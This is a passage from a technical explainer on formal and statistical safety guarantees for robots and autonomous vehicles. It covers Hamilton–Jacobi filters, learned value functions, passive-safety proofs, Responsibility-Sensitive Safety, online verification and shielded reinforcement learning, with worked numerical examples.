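| Wind keeps growing at its recent rate | Grid | 2% | 0.78 |
| Wind stays as last measured | Neural network | 90% | 1.19 |
| Wind keeps growing at its recent rate | Neural network | 34% | 1.02 |

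The filter that assumed the strongest wind everywhere allowed no safety violations, but it was often so cautious that the drone never left its initial safe region. When the filter instead relied on the latest wind measurement, updated only four times a second, the drone descended into wind it couldn't handle.

Tonkens and colleagues' own method falls between these extremes. Suppose the wind limit is 1, the drone measures 0.4, and the wind has been growing by 0.2 per second as the drone descends. At that rate, the wind would reach its limit in 3 seconds, so the filter lets the drone continue only if it can get back to the refuge within that time. This method gave the best results in both columns apart from the zero, but its guarantee is weaker because the wind may start to grow faster. A strictly safe version would always assume the fastest possible growth, which Tonkens and colleagues reject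 as very conservative.

They also flew small real drones between stacked boxes. The adaptive filter kept the drone safe in all five flights. With the filter that relied on the latest measurement, the drone crashed in four out of five. Five flights are weak evidence about a failure rate, and the team only imitated wind, by altering the position data that the drone received.

The gap between 2% and 34% in the table is also worrying because both figures come from the same method, and the main difference is whether a grid or a neural network supplied V. Tonkens and colleagues attribute the higher figure largely to errors in the learned function, and many of the violations in that case happened outside the windy areas.

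### Learned value functions

Neural networks are attractive because they avoid the grid. In DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, a network takes a state and returns an estimate of V. During training, a program picks random states, measures how badly the network's output violates the Hamilton–Jacobi equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Memory use depends on the size of the network, which doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of variables.

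Researchers can attempt much larger problems by learning value functions than by computing them on a grid. Feng, Sahin and colleagues learned value functions for problems with up to 80 variables, for which a grid with 100 points per variable would need 10¹⁶⁰ values. One of their shortcuts also appears in the braking example. When the control and disturbance enter the equations in a simple additive way, the best move for either side is always an extreme one, so the program only has to compare extremes. They also trained a filter that takes more than 16,000 numbers as input to keep a miniature race car safe. It worked on tracks that weren't used in training and on a physical car.

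Such results show that learned filters can prevent collisions, but they don't bound the network's error in every state. Overestimates are dangerous because they make an unsafe state look safe, so the filter stays inactive. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that standard training penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so it does nothing to favor the safer error. They changed the training to push the estimates slightly below the true value, by a chosen margin ε, while preventing the network from declaring every state unsafe.

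They tested this on a standard problem in which one aircraft must avoid a pursuer. Three variables are enough to describe the aircraft relative to each other, but the team also solved the problem with six, using the position and heading of each aircraft. They started from states that the grid solution showed to be safe and let a learned opponent steer the pursuer.

| Description of the same problem | Collisions without a filter | With standard training | With conservative training |
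|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Six variables | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |

With a perfect value function, the first aircraft could have escaped from all of these states. With six variables, conservative training cut the share of unsafe states that the network classified as safe from 1.2% to 0.06%, yet the aircraft still collided in 7.8% of runs. A network can classify nearly all states correctly and still fail often, because a skilled opponent heads for the states that the network misclassifies. The filter uses the network's slope to choose its evasive action, so errors in that slope may also contribute to the collisions.

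The collision rate for a 13-variable drone was 8.5% without a filter, 8.1% with a filter, and 5.2% when the filter was trained conservatively. Some of those collisions may have been unavoidable, but no grid solution exists for that problem to check this against.

Givens and colleagues prove a theorem about the exact solution that their network approximates. To extend it to the network, they would need a limit on the network's error in every state, but they can only estimate one from samples. Using 200,000 random points, they obtained a limit that holds on 99% of the states, with 99.9% confidence. The remaining 1% could contain the states that matter for safety. The result is therefore a statistical statement about most states rather than a guarantee for every state and every disturbance.

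Solanki and colleagues kept the full guarantee. After training, they used an automated solver to search for any state and time at which the network's error exceeded a limit. If the solver found one, they trained the network further on nearby points and searched again. If it proved that none existed, they could enlarge the learned set by a known amount so that it was certain to enclose the true set.

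Solanki and colleagues' example was an object that accelerates along a line, which is essentially the braking vehicle without the disturbance. Their network had 16 neurons, about a hundredth as many as Givens and colleagues' networks. Each of the three successful proofs took the solver between 23 and 92 minutes, and the team couldn't reduce the error limit below 0.243. They acknowledge that the solver limits the size of network they can check, so they obtained the full guarantee only for a problem that a grid could also have solved.

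### Guarantees from data instead of equations

All of these methods need the function f, but data-driven verification works from recordings of the system instead. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* groups data-driven approaches by what they assume beyond the data. The braking vehicle example shows how much these assumptions matter.

If engineers assume only that their test stops are independent random samples of future stops, they must again rely on the zero-failure rule. After 1,000 stops without a collision, the rule gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the collision rate, and a team satisfied with that bound would accept the 9-meter gap nine times out of ten.

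Testers can get a guarantee that doesn't rely on probabilities if they know how much the outcome can change between tests. For steady disturbances between 0 and 1, an increase of 0.1 adds at most 0.2 meters to the stopping distance. Eleven tests at intervals of 0.1 from 0 to 1 therefore determine the distance for every value in between to within 0.1 meters. But the number of tests, like the number of grid points, grows exponentially with the number of quantities varied. Testing eleven values each of disturbance, starting speed and load requires 1,331 tests.

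Engineers can skip nearly all of this work if they know that a stronger disturbance always means a longer stop, because a single test at full disturbance then covers all the weaker ones. The survey describes this structural property, called monotonicity, as a way to draw stronger conclusions from sparse data.

However, a few tests can prove safety only when combined with knowledge from outside those tests. Eleven stops can't rule out unexpected behavior at a disturbance of 0.55, where, for example, an anti-lock system might switch modes. Someone has to rule it out from the physics or the design of the brakes, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that analysis.

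For more complicated machines, researchers often guarantee safety only with a certain probability. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a neural network to predict how a system moves, then measure the network's errors on 1,000 recorded runs. They use these errors to calculate an error band wide enough to contain the true path in at least 90% of new runs. They then compute reachable sets that include the band and check whether those sets avoid unsafe states from 2,000 new starting states.

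Their theorem says that the probability of staying safe for the whole period is at least:

(share of starts that pass − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

N is the number of new starts, α is the share of runs that may leave the error band (set at 10%), and δ is an allowance for an unlucky sample (set at 5%). Even if all 2,000 starts pass, the result is only (1 − 0.03) × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 83%. Under this formula, reaching one failure in 10,000 would take at least about 500 million starts and a much stricter error band.

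The method is still useful for comparing controllers. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, Ma and colleagues' controller had a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 time steps, while none of the five alternatives had a useful guarantee beyond 20. Two alternatives matched it on simulated drones, but only because those drones had learned to stay almost in place.

### Choosing the set of disturbances

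Every method requires someone to decide what D contains. Measurements help, but many natural disturbances have no sharp limit. Rober and colleagues model the disturbance on their boat with a bell curve and cut it off at a chosen number of standard deviations, for example three. Their theorem applies only to disturbances within the cutoff, and a quantity that follows a bell curve goes beyond three standard deviations about once in 370 measurements.

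Safety therefore still depends on how often disturbances stay within D. If the disturbance on the braking vehicle exceeds 1 in one stop out of 10,000, the proof for a 10-meter gap still allows up to one collision in 10,000 stops. Engineers would then need data to show that disturbances stay within the limit often enough. This can be easier than measuring the collision rate directly, because every drive provides data about slopes and wind, even when nothing goes wrong, and a software update doesn't make those data obsolete.

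A safety margin can absorb small mistakes in the model. Givens and colleagues made the pursuing aircraft faster and the other slower without updating the filter. Collision rates stayed roughly constant until the change was about as large as the margin ε used in training, and then rose. They tried margins of up to 0.10, and larger ones made the estimated set of safe states less accurate.

If ice reduces braking by 3 meters per second squared instead of 1, the vehicle needs 16.7 meters to stop from 10 meters per second. The proof for 10 meters is still correct, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes that d never exceeds 1. The barrier function also fails once d exceeds 1, because its rate of change under full braking, v(1 − d)/5, becomes negative.

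Engineers could extend D to 3 and prove safety on ice as well. If the vehicle always followed the speed limit from that proof, its top speed with 10 meters of clear road ahead would drop from 10 to 7.7 meters per second, even on dry roads. Extending D to 6, equivalent to losing the brakes completely, would make it impossible to prove a moving vehicle safe at any speed. Any useful proof about braking therefore excludes some conditions that could occur, and the vehicle needs some way to notice them while it drives. Otherwise, a vehicle that relies on the original proof and starts to brake from 10 meters per second on that ice, 10 meters from an obstacle, will hit it at 6.3 meters per second.

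## What can be proved about moving obstacles

Just as a proof about braking downhill must assume a limit on the slope, a proof about pedestrians must assume a limit on how they move, such as a top speed. Even with such a limit, no controller can prevent every collision. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) describe a car on a highway that is surrounded by other cars and has nowhere to go if one of them swerves into it. They note that a car could avoid this position only by staying in the parking lot. A proof about moving obstacles must therefore specify which collisions the robot has to prevent.

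### Four definitions of safety

Mitsch and colleagues prove theorems for four definitions. Each divides responsibility between the robot and its surroundings differently.

| Definition | What the robot must do | What it may assume about obstacles | Collisions that are not its fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | Never touch an obstacle | They never move | None |
| Passive safety | Never touch an obstacle while moving | They have a known top speed | Something hits the robot while it stands still |
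| Passive friendly safety | Also leave obstacles enough room to stop | They also have a known minimum braking power and maximum reaction time | An obstacle has room to stop but doesn't |
| Passive orientation safety | Avoid everything it could see when it chose its path, and be able to stop before leaving the area it saw | They have a known top speed, and those out of sight keep clear | Something comes from outside its view |

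Passive safety requires few assumptions about obstacles. They may turn or change speed instantly, and may try to hit the robot, as long as they stay below an assumed top speed. But passive safety allows the robot to stop anywhere, including in the path of a moving bus.

Passive friendly safety accounts for the bus by adding its reaction and braking distances to the gap the robot must leave. Suppose the bus travels at 10 meters per second and its driver reacts within a second. If the engineers assume emergency braking at 6 meters per second squared, the robot must leave an extra 18 meters. That would prevent a collision, but standing passengers might still fall, as they did in Tallinn. Assuming gentle braking at 1.5 meters per second squared would raise the extra distance to 43 meters.

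Passive orientation safety suits robots that can't see all around them. Under passive safety, a robot may have to stop when someone comes up close behind, even if driving on would take it away from them. Passive orientation safety makes the person behind responsible for avoiding a collision, much as traffic law usually does. It works best where people can tell which way the robot is looking and where it will go, as on a road with lanes. Two robots with narrow forward vision could still collide if they drove side by side and their paths crossed.

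### How much room a moving robot needs

The robot in these proofs drives forward along curves and makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. It may always brake fully, and if it has stopped, it may stay where it is. It may accelerate or choose a new curve only if the gap to every obstacle is large enough. For passive safety, the condition is:

gap > v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)(A·ε²/2 + ε(v + V))

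Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking power, A its maximum acceleration and V the obstacle's top speed. Consider a delivery robot that travels at 2 meters per second, brakes at 2 meters per second squared, accelerates at up to 1 and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. A pedestrian may walk toward it at 1.5 meters per second. The terms of the formula cover four distances:

1. The robot needs v²/(2b), or 1 meter, to brake from its current speed.
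2. Braking takes v/b, or 1 second, and the pedestrian covers V·v/b, or 1.5 meters, in that time.
3. Before its next decision, the robot may accelerate for 0.1 seconds. It covers 0.205 meters and the pedestrian covers 0.15, which makes 0.355 meters together.
4. The robot is then moving faster and takes longer to stop. This adds A/b times the distance in the previous step, or about 0.18 meters.

The total is 3.03 meters. If the obstacle cannot move, V is zero and the robot needs 1.31 meters. For a cyclist at 6 meters per second, it needs 8.21 meters. The robot takes up to 1.15 seconds to stop, so every extra meter per second of obstacle speed adds 1.15 meters to the required gap. Better brakes shorten both the robot's stopping distance and the time in which the cyclist can approach. If the robot can brake at 5 meters per second squared, the required gap for the cyclist falls to 3.77 meters.

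The proof also measures distance cautiously, counting only the larger of the separations along two perpendicular axes, which simplifies the arithmetic. A pedestrian diagonally ahead may therefore have to be as far away as 4.29 meters instead of 3.03.

### The proof

Mitsch and colleagues prove the theorem with an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true whatever the robot and the obstacles do next. For passive safety, the invariant is that whenever the robot is moving:

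gap > v²/(2b) + V·v/b

The right side is the room the robot needs if it starts braking now. It is positive whenever the robot moves, so the robot cannot be touching anything at that moment. The robot starts from a standstill, where the invariant requires nothing. The rest of the proof checks each of its options:

- If the robot stays stopped, the invariant still requires nothing.
- If it brakes for t seconds, the gap shrinks by at most vt − bt²/2 + Vt. Its lower speed reduces the room it needs by exactly the same amount, so the gap remains large enough.
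- If it accelerates, the gap was more than 3.03 meters beforehand and shrinks by at most 0.355 meters in 0.1 seconds, so more than 2.68 meters remain. The robot now travels at 2.1 meters per second, and at that speed it needs 2.68 meters to brake.

Because every option preserves the invariant, the result holds for any number of decisions. It also holds for any number of obstacles, since braking is the right response to all of them at once. Further theorems cover obstacles that change speed between the robot's decisions and obstacles that each have their own top speed. Mitsch and colleagues checked the proofs, including those for curved paths, in the theorem prover KeYmaera. The program found 85% of the steps automatically, but people had to supply the invariants.

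They also proved versions of the theorem that allow for errors in the robot's sensors and brakes. The table shows how such errors change the gap for the pedestrian.

| Error the proof allows for | Change to the condition | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.03 meters |
| Measured position is off by up to 0.1 meters | Add 0.1 meters | 3.13 meters |
| Measured speed is off by up to 0.1 meters per second | Add 0.1 to the measured speed | 3.23 meters |
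| Brakes deliver only half their power | Halve b | 5.71 meters |

Small measurement errors matter little compared with weak brakes. But the theorems assume that all of these errors are bounded, for example that a measured position is off by at most 0.1 meters. None of them covers a camera that misses a pedestrian completely.

### Assuming that others follow the rules

On a highway, passive safety requires impractically large gaps. Suppose one car follows another, both traveling at 20 meters per second. The rear car responds within 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 meters per second squared in that time, and then brakes at 5 meters per second squared. The passive-safety condition requires a gap of 148 meters because it allows for the front car instantly reversing direction and driving straight at the rear one.

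In their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues replace this assumption with one about reasonable driving. They start from the legal duty of care, under which drivers must prepare for other people's reasonable mistakes but not for everything imaginable. They formalize five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

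For the first rule, the worst case is that the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. The safe distance is:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

The rear car has speed v, response time ρ, maximum acceleration a and braking power b. The front car has speed w and never brakes harder than B. The safe distance is the farthest the rear car could travel before it stops minus the shortest distance the front car could travel before it stops, or zero if the result is negative. With B set to 8 meters per second squared, the rear car could travel 54 meters and the front car travels at least 25 meters, so a gap of 29 meters is enough.

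If the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond within ρ seconds and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that it never hits the front car is an induction much like the one for passive safety. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof of this part of RSS, made with KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera. It also describes how to turn the verified model into Python code that engineers can test in simulation.

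A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short, and the one that became too short last determines who must act. If a car drifts toward another in the next lane, it must stop drifting. If both cars were already in the same lane and the rear one came too close, the rear one must brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there are no collisions on a multi-lane road if everyone responds this way. When another car doesn't, a car must also try to evade it, if it can do so without breaking its duties toward others.

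The guarantee depends heavily on B. If the front car can brake at 10 meters per second squared, the rear car needs a gap of 34 meters. With only 29 meters and braking at 5 meters per second squared, the rear car would hit the front car even if it hadn't accelerated first. Setting B to infinity would make the guarantee hold however hard the front car brakes, but the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary and leave 54 meters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should choose such values, because the values determine what drivers may expect of one another.

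### Checking each plan against every legal movement

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, object that other drivers may not follow RSS's common-sense rules. They also criticize RSS for lacking a formal specification against which a car could check its plans, though *Slow Down, Move Over* has since supplied one for driving in a single lane. In their own method, called online verification, a program checks every plan while the car drives:

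1. An ordinary planner proposes a path, based on what others will most likely do.
2. The program computes every place that each other road user could legally occupy over the next few seconds. This is a reachable set, limited by traffic rules as well as physics.
3. It finds the last moment on the proposed path at which the car could still avoid all of these places.
4. It plans an escape from that moment that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a permitted place.
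5. If it finds an escape, the car may follow the new path up to that moment. If not, the car keeps to the escape it verified earlier.

A car that starts with one verified escape therefore always has one to fall back on. The planner doesn't need to be reliable, because the car follows only paths that the program has checked. *SanDRA* (2025) uses this approach to let a large language model make driving decisions. On a highway, its escapes can end by handing control to a cruise controller that researchers have already proved safe.

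*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) explains why its prediction of other road users covers legal movements. If it covered everything physically possible, a car could never pass an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road, because the other driver might swerve across. If it covered only likely movements, an unlikely one could cause a crash. The prediction also includes imaginary road users wherever the car's view is blocked.

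People often break traffic rules, so Koschi makes the limits adjustable and has the program relax them for anyone it detects breaking them. This helps with a driver who has been speeding for a while, but less with a sudden violation. Pek and Althoff's settings assume that pedestrians move at no more than 2 meters per second and accelerate at no more than 0.6 meters per second squared. If a pedestrian starts to sprint, the program can widen its prediction only afterward, when the car may already be too close to stop. The theorem does not rule out an injury in this case, even though the pedestrian might be legally at fault.

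### What the tests of online verification found

Pek and Althoff tested the method in 127 driving experiments with a BMW, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one experiment, they gave the car a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored a foam car in its lane. The verified escape stopped the BMW just in front of the foam car. In others, the BMW swerved around a simulated vehicle that had cut in and braked, and around a foam pedestrian whose movement the computer simulated. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for critical situations recorded in real city traffic. The car executed only safe paths, even when its planner was unaware of other road users.

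By the zero-failure rule, 127 successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 2.4%, and the researchers chose the situations themselves. The experiments are better evidence that the method is practical, because the calculations took less than 40 milliseconds and a real car followed the planned escapes.

Pek and Althoff also measured how often the method would interfere with normal driving. They recorded four trips by human drivers on a 17-kilometer route near Munich and afterward checked the drivers' actions as if a planner had proposed them. They report only the trip with the most interventions, on which the program would have stepped in at 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.6%. They examined each intervention by hand and judged about half of them justified.

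| Reason for the intervention | Share of that group |
|---|---|
| Justified: the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 55% |
| Justified: the sensors' picture of the surroundings was too uncertain | 38% |
| Justified: a pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 6% |
| Unjustified: the program didn't know who had the right of way | 61% |
| Unjustified: the optimization software failed to find an escape that existed | 26% |
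| Unjustified: another vehicle left the mapped area | 13% |

The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. This is encouraging, but the program did not control the car in that traffic, so the study can't show how drivers behind it would have reacted to the braking. Adding right-of-way rules to the program would remove most of the unjustified interventions, but the guarantee would then depend on other drivers yielding when they should.

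### Learning limits from recordings

Engineers can also measure how people move and derive a limit from the data. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a program's past prediction errors into a limit that holds with a chosen probability. Ma and colleagues used it to build the error band in their method for systems with unknown dynamics.

Suppose a program predicts a pedestrian's position over the next 1.15 seconds, the longest the delivery robot takes to stop. Engineers run it on recordings of 999 pedestrians that they didn't use to build it. For each pedestrian, they note the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions. They then take the 950th smallest of these errors, say 0.6 meters.

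If the next pedestrian comes from the same population, that person's error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no more than 0.6 meters. In general, with n recordings and an accepted chance α of exceeding the limit, the engineers take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

When the program predicts that a pedestrian will come no closer, the robot needs 1.31 meters for its own movement and 0.6 meters for prediction error, or 1.91 meters in total instead of the 3.03 meters that passive safety requires. The method works with any prediction program, but a less accurate one requires larger gaps.

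However, one pedestrian in 20 may exceed the limit. Most of those who do won't collide with the robot, since they would also have to move toward it at the wrong moment, but the theorem no longer rules out a collision. Reducing the chance of exceeding the limit to one in a million takes at least 999,999 recordings, and with that minimum, the limit is the largest error among them. Conformal prediction is therefore limited by a lack of data about rare events, much as road testing is.

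The 95% is also an average over all pedestrians. If 3% of pedestrians are children who run unpredictably, the limit could fail for all of them and still hold for 95% of people overall. Engineers can calculate a separate limit for children, but only if they have enough recordings of children and the robot can recognize a child.

The most doubtful assumption is that future pedestrians come from the same population as the recorded ones. People adjust their steps to the robot, so recordings made around a slow robot that keeps its distance may not describe how people move around a faster one. An engineer who uses the new limit to let the robot drive closer to people may change the behavior the limit was based on.

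### Whether a provably safe robot can get anywhere

The passive-safety theorem always allows the robot to stand still, so a robot can be provably safe without ever moving. Under the formula, this becomes a practical problem when pedestrians are assumed to approach quickly. If the nearest pedestrian is 1 meter away and could approach at 1.5 meters per second, the delivery robot may accelerate only while it is slower than 0.71 meters per second, a slow walk that would still get it through a crowd. If its makers assume that anyone nearby might approach at 6 meters per second, the limit drops to 0.03 meters per second, and the robot practically stops.

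Mitsch and colleagues calculate similar limits for a robot that passes through a doorway with 25 centimeters to spare. With only stationary obstacles, one of their example robots can go through at up to 0.61 meters per second. If obstacles may move at up to 1 meter per second, its limit drops to 0.12 meters per second. Another robot reacts more slowly and faces obstacles that may move at up to 2 meters per second, and it can't go through.

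Some of this caution is avoidable. A robot that assumes a separate maximum speed for each obstacle doesn't have to allow for a wall moving as fast as a cyclist. The basic condition also assumes that the robot will accelerate as hard as it can. A refined version uses the acceleration the robot actually chooses, which reduces the distance the delivery robot needs to keep a steady speed near the pedestrian from 3.03 meters to 2.85.

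These refinements still don't prove that the robot will arrive. Mitsch and colleagues point out that an obstacle could move into the robot's path and then block every new path the robot tries. Two robots might also be headed for the same spot. A liveness proof therefore has to exclude some behavior that the safety proof allows.

Their simplest liveness theorem shows that a robot on a straight lane with no obstacles can reach a goal region and stop there, and that it never overshoots. The region must be long enough for the robot to react and brake from its approach speed. The delivery robot needs about 11 centimeters at 0.5 meters per second.

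That theorem shows only that the robot can arrive if it makes the right choices. A stricter version removes the robot's freedom to brake or wait without a reason, so the robot arrives before a deadline in every possible run. The deadline must allow time to reach the approach speed, cover the distance at that speed, stop, and react. If the goal region is 10 meters away, any deadline longer than 20.85 seconds is enough.

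The intersection theorem covers one moving obstacle. The robot goes first if it can cross safely even when the obstacle speeds up, and goes behind if that is safe even when the obstacle slows down. Otherwise, it follows the passive-safety rules and waits. To prove that the robot can cross, Mitsch and colleagues assume that the obstacle never turns back and never drops below a minimum speed. For example, a pedestrian 3 meters from the crossing point who walks at no less than 0.5 meters per second will reach it within 6 seconds. A robot waiting 5 meters away can then cross in about 3.3 more seconds.

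A real pedestrian may stop in the middle to read a message, which breaks the liveness assumption. The robot may then wait indefinitely, but the safety theorem still applies because it assumes only a top speed for the pedestrian. A wrong assumption is more serious in the safety proof than in the liveness proof because it can lead to an injury rather than a late delivery. Mitsch and colleagues write that a safety proof combined with ordinary tests of progress is often enough in practice.

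Recent work tries to make robots less conservative by learning exactly which states are safe near moving obstacles. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, trains neural networks on Hamilton–Jacobi solutions so that a robot can use what they learn in real time. The safety function is the distance to the obstacles, which a program computes directly, minus an amount supplied by the network to account for the robot's speed and limited ability to turn or brake. This amount is never negative, so no network error can cause a position inside a detected obstacle to be classified as safe.

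It can still subtract too little, which makes a state look safe when the robot can no longer avoid a collision. In simulations and in experiments with ground robots and drones, Derajić found that robots using the learned functions avoided collisions better than those using methods based on geometry or hand-designed rules, especially near moving obstacles.

To handle a changing number of obstacles, Derajić's method learns a function for the robot and a single obstacle, then combines one copy of it for each nearby obstacle. But a robot that can avoid each of two obstacles separately can't always avoid both. For example, a drone might have to turn left to avoid one approaching object and right to avoid another. The passive-safety proof avoids this difficulty because a ground robot can respond to every obstacle by braking, and the theorem permits collisions that happen after the robot has stopped.

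## Guarantees before training: limiting what a learning system may try

Under the passive-safety proof, the robot may choose any path. The only restriction is that it must not accelerate when the gap is too small, so the proof holds for any controller that obeys this limit, including one not yet written. Engineers can use such limits to keep a robot safe while it is still learning to drive.

Developers who use reinforcement learning usually discourage accidents with a penalty in the score, but the controller learns nothing from the penalty until an accident happens. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut along a ledge, and a gust knocks it off once in 100 attempts. It will take the shortcut about 100 times on average before its first fall, and until then its scores will favor the shortcut.

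A penalty for unsafe behavior doesn't guarantee that the finished controller is safe either. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) trained a controller to keep a simulated ball bouncing with as few hits as possible. The controller lost 1 point for each hit and 1,000 for letting the ball come to rest, yet it was still unsafe after training. This is probably because reinforcement learning maximizes an average. A controller that saves one hit per run by accepting a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure gains 1 point and loses only 0.1 on average. Brorholt and colleagues tested several penalties on five simulated systems and found that larger penalties made the controllers safer but did not guarantee safety.

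Curcio and colleagues distinguish safe exploration, which means avoiding failures while the controller learns, from safe deployment, which means that the finished controller meets its requirements before anyone uses it. A shield, which is a safety filter that engineers compute before training, can serve both goals. It limits the actions of the system while it learns, and engineers can leave it in place afterward.

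### How to compute a shield

The computation needs a list of states, a list of actions, and every result that each action could have under the allowed disturbances. It works by elimination:

1. Start with every state that is not itself a failure.
2. Remove each state in which no action keeps the system inside the remaining set for every disturbance.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.
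4. In each state that is left, allow only the actions that keep the system inside the set for every disturbance.

The repetition is necessary because removing one state can leave its neighbors without a safe action. The process must stop because there are finitely many states, and the remaining states form the largest safe set in the model. This is the same game against the wind as in Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, but with a finite number of states.

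In a simple example, a robot moves along a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 5. A wall stops it from going below cell 0, and cell 5 is a drop. At each step the robot moves −1, 0 or +1, and a gust then adds 0 or +1 to the move.

The program starts with cells 0 to 4. In cell 4, a move of −1 takes the robot to cell 3 or leaves it in cell 4, depending on the gust, so cell 4 has a safe action. Every other cell has one too, so the first round removes no cells, and the program only has to check which actions to allow.

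| Cell | Move −1 | Move 0 | Move +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 4 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The robot can now try allowed moves at random throughout training. If no gust exceeds +1, each move leaves it in a cell that also has an allowed move, so it never reaches the drop. The table doesn't depend on the robot's task or on the learning algorithm.

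Now suppose that gusts can add up to +2. From cell 4, even a move of −1 could end in cell 5, so the first round removes cell 4. A robot in cell 3 could end up in cell 4 whatever it does, so the second round removes cell 3. The next three rounds remove cells 2, 1 and 0, leaving the safe set empty. No cell is safe because a steady gust of +2 carries the robot at least one cell toward the drop at every step, so it falls within five steps even from cell 0.

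No controller could keep the robot safe against these gusts, and the engineers know this before the robot has moved. More training can't help, but a motor strong enough to move −2 would make all five cells safe again.

### The first shields for learning systems

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning, building on earlier work by Bloem and others on shields for conventional systems. One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. When its valve is open, 1 to 2 liters flow in every second, and up to 1 liter per second can flow out at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

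Because of the three-second rule, the shield must act before the water level becomes unsafe. If the valve opens, as much as 6 liters could flow in before it is allowed to close again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 liters. When the level gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 liters, since 3 could drain while the valve is closed.

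Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields prevent every violation in any environment that fits the model. They also prove that the shields interfere as little as possible, forbidding an action only if some behavior the model allows could then lead to a violation. If the real tank fills faster than the model allows, neither result applies.

Shields were tested in simulation on robots in small grids, a car driving around a block, a submarine video game and the water tank. Computing the shields for the grids, the car and the tank took 2 seconds or less. The car never crashed with a shield and learned faster, whereas without one it was still crashing at the end of its training. The water-tank controllers learned an optimal strategy with or without a shield, but needed much less time with one. In the submarine game, the shield prevented all violations and left the score unchanged.

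A shielded controller may learn faster because it spends no time on actions that end in a crash. A shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the controller's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. In the second case, the developers must decide how to score an action that the robot never carried out. On a grid with a moving opponent, only one of the tested versions found the best path. It let the controller rank three actions, had the shield pick the highest-ranked safe one, and gave no penalty for unsafe proposals. The other shielded versions were safe but settled on a worse path.

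A controller trained this way may also come to depend on its shield. If the shield silently corrects unsafe proposals, training does not discourage the controller from making them. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield active after training.

### Proved shields and sampled shields

Real machines have too many possible states to list. The bouncing ball can have any height and speed within a range, so Brorholt and colleagues divided the range into small cells and treated each cell as one state. The elimination then requires knowing which cells the ball could reach from each cell. A proof must cover the infinitely many combinations of height and speed in each cell, so it needs a reachable-set calculation for every cell and action.

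They proposed a method that needs much less computation. Their program picks a few evenly spaced points in each cell, simulates the ball from those points, and records where it ends up. If the points miss a possible result, the shield may allow an unsafe action. To check for this, they tested each shield in a million runs with a controller that chose actions at random.

| Method | Cell width | Computing time | Result |
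|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points per cell | 0.02 | 2 minutes | An unsafe run occurred |
| 16 points per cell | 0.02 | 2 minutes | No unsafe run |
| 16 points per cell | 0.01 | 19 minutes | No unsafe run |
| Reachable sets, longer time steps | 0.01 | 24.5 hours | Could not confirm that the starting state is safe |
| Reachable sets, shorter time steps | 0.01 | 41 hours | Proved safe |

Only the 41-hour shield is proved. The sampled shields that passed have strong statistical support. By the zero-failure rule, a million runs without a failure give 99% confidence that fewer than about five runs in a million fail. But this figure applies to a controller that acts at random, which Brorholt and colleagues chose because a trained one might have learned to avoid danger and so not test the shield properly. Training could also bring a controller closer to danger, since one rewarded for hitting the ball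 less often has a reason to stay near the edge of the safe set, where a missing result would matter most.

Better coordinates can greatly reduce the computation. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same ball by its speed and mechanical energy instead of its speed and height. Energy stays constant while the ball is in free fall, so its path runs along the rows of the grid instead of cutting across them. This change reduced the number of cells from 520,000 to 650 and the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds.

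A shield computed in the new coordinates is provably safe in the old ones too, as long as the program finds every cell that the system can reach. The program used sampling, which can miss cells, so the 1.3-second shield is not proved safe. The smaller grid should also make proofs easier, because each cell removed saves several reachable-set calculations. Finding good coordinates is difficult. For a pole balanced on a cart, the researchers knew of no suitable constant quantity, so they derived a transformation from a rough first shield. This reduced the grid only from 900 cells to 400.

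### Shields that accept a small risk

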